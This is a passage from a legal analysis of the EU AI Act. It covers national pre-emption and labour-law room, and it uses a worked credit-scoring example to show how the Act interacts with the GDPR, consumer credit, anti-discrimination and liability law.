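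But no article of the AI Act forbids member states from restricting systems that comply with it. EU product laws commonly have such an article, for example Article 24 of the Medical Devices Regulation. The AI Act has a comparable sentence only in recital 1. The argument for full harmonisation is therefore convincing where the Act sets requirements, but much less so for systems for which it sets none. The chatbot safety test would still be hard to defend, because a duty to pass a national test before sale is a classic obstacle to trade under Article 34 TFEU.

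### The evidence for national freedom over use

Member states have more freedom to regulate how AI systems are used. In a 2022 opinion, the Council Legal Service wrote that, apart from live face recognition, the draft contained no harmonised rules on the use of high-risk systems. It described the duties on users as "minimum conditions" that national law would complement. However, it referred elsewhere in the opinion to harmonised rules on "use". Its lawyers were defending the choice of Article 114, which did not require them to decide what states could add. The final Act also gives deployers more duties than the draft did, such as informing people about certain decisions made with high-risk systems.

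Several articles of the final Act preserve national powers expressly:

- Article 2(11) allows laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI.
- Article 5(5) leaves states to decide whether police may use live face recognition within the Act's limits, and allows stricter laws.
- Article 26(3) keeps other national duties on deployers of high-risk systems alongside the duties to follow instructions and arrange human oversight.
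- Article 26(10) allows stricter laws on face recognition from recorded material.
- Article 50(6) preserves other national transparency duties for deployers.
- Article 99 leaves states to set penalties within the Act's framework.

A company could argue from this list that the legislators wrote permissions where they wanted them, so all other national rules are forbidden. That reading fits recital 1, which requires explicit authorisation, but not the wording of Articles 26(3) and 50(6). Those articles leave other national duties unaffected, which implies that states already have the power to impose them.

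Baldini argues that Article 50(6) protects only national duties for the systems listed in Article 50, so neither the French law nor Italy's notice duty can rely on it. The text does not clearly support him, because the clause refers to "deployers of AI systems" without that restriction. His reading would also have the odd result that states could add to the duties in Article 50 but could not create duties where it imposes none. The French law is probably compatible with the Act, particularly since it governs how public bodies explain their own decisions.

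National rules on use must also respect free movement. Baldini relies on *Italian Trailers* (Case C-110/05), in which the Court held that a ban on using a product can restrict trade as much as a ban on selling it. Italy had forbidden motorcycles to tow trailers, so hardly anyone there would buy a motorcycle trailer. Baldini expects strict scrutiny of AI rules and doubts that Italy's notice duty would survive it. But Italy won the trailers case, because the Court accepted road safety as a justification and allowed a simple general rule even though a narrower ban might have been possible. A duty to tell clients about AI is also a much lighter burden than a ban, and protecting clients is a recognised public interest.

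He also predicts that the Court will favour the market over rights, because he thinks it did so with the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which rested on the predecessor of Article 114. His own examples, *Promusicae* and *Satamedia*, partly contradict this, because the Court left national authorities considerable room to balance data protection against other interests. *ASNEF* (Case C-468/10) supports him better, since the Court stopped Spain from adding a condition to the directive's rules on lawful processing. But the directive had a specific article on the matter, and the AI Act has no such article for most systems.

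As a last resort, a state facing full harmonisation can use Article 114(4) to (8) TFEU. It may keep an existing law for reasons such as public health, public security or the environment. To introduce a new one, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU measure. Either kind of law needs the Commission's approval. The Commission normally has six months to decide, and the law counts as approved if it does not. For a new public health problem, a state can only ask the Commission to consider proposing EU measures. The government worried about teenagers and chatbots could not use Article 114 to introduce a new law, because its concern is not about the environment or workplaces.

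No court appears to have ruled on pre-emption under the Act. In November 2025 Baldini treated a judgment as still to come. Agrati wrote in July of that year that infringement proceedings against Italy remained possible. The question could also arise in an ordinary dispute, for example if an Italian lawyer contests a sanction for failing to tell a client about their use of AI.

### Why labour law has the most room

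Article 2(11) comes close to minimum harmonisation for workers. The Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work. A member state could extend that duty to every AI system, require consultation with unions, or forbid some uses altogether. Italy's Law 132/2025 has an article on AI at work that includes a duty to inform workers. That article is less likely to conflict with the Act than the law's Article 13, on the professions, because Article 13 protects clients, whom Article 2(11) does not cover.

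The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, sets further minimum protections for people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Platforms may not process data on their emotional state or private conversations, and a human must take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Several of these protections also cover the self-employed, who may not count as "workers" under Article 2(11) of the AI Act. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and they may go beyond it. According to Recital 9, the AI Act does not affect the Directive. A rider may therefore have stronger rights when algorithms manage their work than an office worker whose country has added nothing to the Act.

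### The gap before the high-risk duties start

The 2026 amending Regulation postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, which made the question of pre-emption more pressing. If the Act already bars national rules, companies could sell high-risk systems until those dates without having to meet EU or national AI requirements.

Other law still applies in the meantime, including the GDPR, discrimination law and labour law. The Act's bans have also applied since February 2025. The gap concerns only the duties specific to high-risk AI.

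Whether states may fill the gap for now depends on when pre-emption begins. Article 1 already applies, but the articles a national rule would contradict do not yet apply. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (Case C-129/96), the Court held that before a directive's deadline, states must refrain from measures that would seriously compromise its intended result. If judges apply the same standard to the AI Act, a temporary national law might survive, provided it ended when the EU duties began.

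Suppose a state wants to check exam-scoring software for bias before the end of 2027. It could require universities to test the software they use, since Article 26(3) will allow such duties even after the postponed rules start to apply. Requiring the software company to obtain a national certificate would be riskier, because a separate certificate in each country would create the fragmentation that the Act was meant to prevent. The Commission would probably object when the state notified it of the draft law.

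The gap will last longer for some products. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private school that buys exam-scoring software in 2026 could keep using an unchanged version for years, and national duties on the school may then be the only AI-specific check on the software.

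## Credit scoring under the AI Act, data protection law and consumer law

Several other EU laws apply to AI credit scoring alongside the AI Act. Suppose Marta applies to a bank in December 2026 for a €12,000 loan to buy a car. The bank buys a score from a credit agency, whose software uses past borrowers' records to estimate how likely she is to repay. Her score is below the bank's minimum, and the bank's computer rejects her application within seconds.

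Annex III of the Act lists AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Under Recital 12, a system that only carries out rules written by people is not an AI system, so a points table drawn up by a bank's staff would probably fall outside the Act. The GDPR and consumer law would apply to a consumer's credit application either way.

### What "without prejudice" means

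A law that is "without prejudice" to another leaves the other law fully in force. Recitals 9 and 10 apply this principle to most of the EU law that affects Marta, and Article 2 makes it binding in part. Article 2(7) covers data protection law, and Article 2(9) covers other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety.

A bank that meets every requirement of the AI Act can therefore still break the GDPR, and Marta can rely on whichever law helps her most. The laws overlap because they work differently. Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the design duties the Act places on organisations with the rights the GDPR gives directly to individuals.

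Recital 9 is broader than Article 2(9), since it also mentions fundamental rights, employment and compensation. This matters little, because an EU law doesn't repeal another by failing to mention it. The article is broader in one respect. It isn't limited to "existing" Union law, as the recital is, so it should also protect consumer laws adopted later. The next such law could be the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Pliauškaitė writes in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that it covers manipulative design and unfair personalisation.

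### The GDPR and the credit agencies

Article 22 GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

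In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the CJEU rejected credit agencies' long-standing argument that Article 22 did not concern them because the lender makes the decision. A lender had refused credit to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete allegedly wrong entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret.

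The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The CJEU was also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the lender's action counted as a decision. They would then have a right to information from the bank, which did not know how the score was calculated, but not from the agency that produced it.

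Marta's case is easier, since no human took part at either stage. The ruling would matter more if a clerk had signed the refusal, because the agency's score would still count as a decision provided the clerk had largely followed it. The Court did not define how much reliance is "strong". An agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it needs their consent or a law that authorises scoring. The German court doubted whether Germany's provision on scoring was valid for this purpose, and the CJEU left that question to the German court.

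*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, shows what Marta can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the check worked. Article 15(1)(h) GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Telling customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Member states may not make a general rule that excludes trade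 secrets from the right of access.

### Three rights to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a similar right for decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must significantly affect a person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it need not be fully automated. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so it mainly fills gaps left by the GDPR and consumer law.

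The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, adds a third right for consumers. It has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, though not ordinary mortgages.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation required | Decision based solely on automated processing | Any automated processing of personal data in the assessment | Decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system |
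| Who must explain | Credit agency or lender | Lender | Deployer |
| What they must explain | How they used the person's data to reach the result | Logic, risks and effect of the automated processing | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |
| Human review | Yes, if the decision relies on contract or consent | Yes | No |

The Directive is the most useful of the three for Marta. The bank must tell her that it used automated processing and that she can ask for a human assessment. She can then obtain an explanation, give her own view and have the bank review both the assessment and the refusal. If the score missed a recent pay rise, she can tell someone who can change the decision. She has no right to the loan itself, and the rights she does have depend on her country having written the Directive into national law.

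Marta probably cannot use Article 86 until December 2027. The article is outside the chapter that the legislators postponed in 2026, but it depends on that chapter's rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Its wording may also recreate the gap that the Court closed in *SCHUFA*. Article 86 gives the right against a deployer that took the decision. In Marta's case, the agency operates the AI system, while the bank takes the decision and may see only the score. A court could treat the score as the agency's own decision, as in *SCHUFA*, but the article does not settle whether it should.

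A self-employed person who wants a business loan would need Article 86 more than a consumer would. The Directive does not cover them because they are not borrowing as a consumer. Article 22 GDPR may not apply either if a bank employee weighs the score against other evidence.

### Collective actions

Few people would go to court over one refused loan, but Directive (EU) 2020/1828 lets approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue businesses that harm many consumers by breaching certain EU laws. These laws already included the GDPR, and the AI Act amended the Directive to include the Act as well.

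An association that finds an unlawful scoring system can ask a court to stop the practice without proving that any consumer lost money. It can also seek redress for consumers, but only if another EU or national rule entitles them to it. This seriously limits claims based on the AI Act, which gives individuals no right to compensation. Claims that also rely on the GDPR are easier to bring.

### Discrimination and complaints

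Suppose Marta suspects that her postcode lowered her score because she lives in a district with many Roma families. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination based on characteristics including ethnic origin, sex, age and disability. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so the detailed duties on private lenders come from directives. Directive 2000/43/EC bans discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, and Directive 2004/113/EC does the same for sex.

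In *CHEZ* (Case C-83/14), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters at normal height in most places but six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read. The Court held that a shopkeeper in the district could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination although she was not Roma herself, because the practice also affected her. A postcode rule could raise the same issue. Under Directive 2000/43/EC, the bank would have to justify the rule once Marta had established facts that suggest discrimination, though she may struggle to get those facts from an opaque system.

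In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on an automated lending decision. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, had refused a man credit for building materials after scoring him on statistics about people of his age, sex, native language and place of residence, without examining his own income. It admitted that it would have granted the credit if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. The Tribunal prohibited the practice under equality law and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the order. That law applied whether or not the lender's system counted as AI.

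EU directives long did little about discrimination outside employment on grounds such as age and disability. Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive now requires that the conditions for obtaining credit do not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter. Lenders may still offer different terms if objective criteria justify them.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, Marta may complain to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the Act gives her no right to a ruling on her case and no claim against the bank.

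Under the GDPR, a credit applicant can complain to a data protection authority, challenge the authority's decision in court and sue the bank or agency directly. On the day of the main *SCHUFA* judgment, the CJEU held in Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22 that courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint. A complaint under the GDPR is therefore better than one under the AI Act, unless the problem is one that only the AI Act covers, such as missing technical documentation.

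### Compensation for a refused loan

Recital 9 leaves compensation under Directive 85/374/EEC, the EU's product liability law since 1985, "unaffected and fully applicable". Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 Directive for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent.

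If Marta has to take a more expensive loan elsewhere, her loss is purely economic, and the new Directive does not cover it. The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination as independent grounds for liability. The 1985 Directive would not have covered Marta's loss either.

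If the refusal caused a recognised psychological illness, she could try to bring a claim. She would still have to show that the scoring software was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. A court may well doubt that an inaccurate credit score makes software defective in this sense.

Article 82 GDPR is more promising because it covers both financial and non-material damage. In *Österreichische Post* (Case C-300/21), the CJEU held that compensation requires actual damage, not just a breach of the GDPR, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Marta would have to prove that the unlawful processing caused her loss, which could be difficult because the bank might argue that a human would also have rejected her. She might also have a claim under national equality law if the refusal was discriminatory.

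The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to ease some of these problems of proof. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. It could have helped Marta if national law already recognised her loss, but it would not have created a new right to compensation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so that October. National courts therefore still apply their own rules on fault and proof.

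### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The hardest overlap is a conflict between protecting people from discrimination and protecting their sensitive data. Checking whether a scoring system disadvantages an ethnic minority usually requires knowing which applicants belong to it. But Article 9 GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Sex and age are not on that list, so a bank can check for bias against women without an exception to Article 9.

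Article 9(2)(g) GDPR allows an exception for a substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it. The original Article 10(5) of the AI Act was such a law, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In the 2026 amending Regulation, the European Parliament and Council replaced it with Article 4a, because bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system and can occur in systems that are not high-risk.

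| | Article 9 GDPR | Original Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use the data | Anyone covered by an exception, such as explicit consent | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system or model |
| Test for bias detection | Depends on the exception | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Can a bank test scoring software it bought? | Only with consent or another exception | Same as under Article 9 | Yes, if it meets the conditions |

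Article 4a keeps the safeguards of the old rule. The user must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also secure the sensitive data, limit access to them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a allows these users to test for bias but does not require them to.

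The data protection authorities had objected to the Commission's draft in a joint opinion adopted in January 2026. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions. They supported the general aim of simplifying the Act's implementation. But according to a summary on Mondaq, they wanted sensitive data to be used only where strictly necessary and where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious.

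The legislators accepted the first point. The Council's negotiating position restored the strict necessity test, as SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* reported, and the final text keeps it. The legislators accepted the second point only in part, because Article 4a requires a likely negative effect on fundamental rights but does not say how serious that effect must be. A bank could argue that any measurable difference between ethnic groups is enough, and a data protection authority could disagree.

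Article 4a may also be difficult to use because one of its safeguards forbids the user to send the sensitive data to other parties or let them access it. Marta's bank could find that the score treats Roma applicants worse, but it could not send the underlying data to the agency or software company that can correct the model. It could probably share anonymous overall results. The duty to delete the data causes a similar difficulty, because bias can return after an update and the bank would then have to collect the data again.

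The bank may use the data only to test the system. The Consumer Credit Directive bans using Article 9 data to assess whether a consumer can repay, so the bank cannot correct a bias by adding ethnicity to the score.

### Awaited guidance and a separate GDPR reform

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In November 2025, the EDPS expected them in early 2026, according to Andrews's *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*. In mid-June 2026, *A view from Brussels*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said a first draft "could come soon" and a final version was possible by the end of the year. No draft appears to have come out by early December, so banks have to interpret Article 4a without official guidance.

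The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen the rule on automated decisions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the proposal would abandon the current general ban, which has exceptions. The first compromise text in the Council appeared to drop this change, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

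The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position includes new safeguards to allow the use of sensitive data in training AI models, but talks could not start until the Parliament had agreed its own position. The proposal was still in the legislative process in early December, so the *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* rulings remain good law for now. If the final law relaxed Article 22 of the GDPR, the "without prejudice" clause in the AI Act would not preserve the old protection, because the clause leaves the GDPR in force as amended.

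### Recital 11 and online intermediaries

The binding counterpart of recital 11 is Article 2(5), which refers to Chapter II of the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. Under that chapter, a company that hosts users' content is generally not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out.

Suppose Marta finds a fake lender's advertisement on a loan comparison website. The website does not lose its hosting protection merely because it uses AI to rank advertisements. In *YouTube and Cyando* (Joined Cases C-682/18 and C-683/18), the CJEU held that automatic indexing and recommendations do not by themselves show that a platform knows about specific illegal content. If the website's own chatbot generates a false loan offer, however, the protection probably does not apply, because no user supplied the content.

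The protection is also narrower where personal data are involved. In *Russmedia* (Case C-492/23), decided in December 2025, an anonymous user of an online marketplace had posted a false advertisement presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The Court held that the marketplace was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. The case concerned the E-Commerce Directive, but the Digital Services Act took over its hosting rule largely unchanged.
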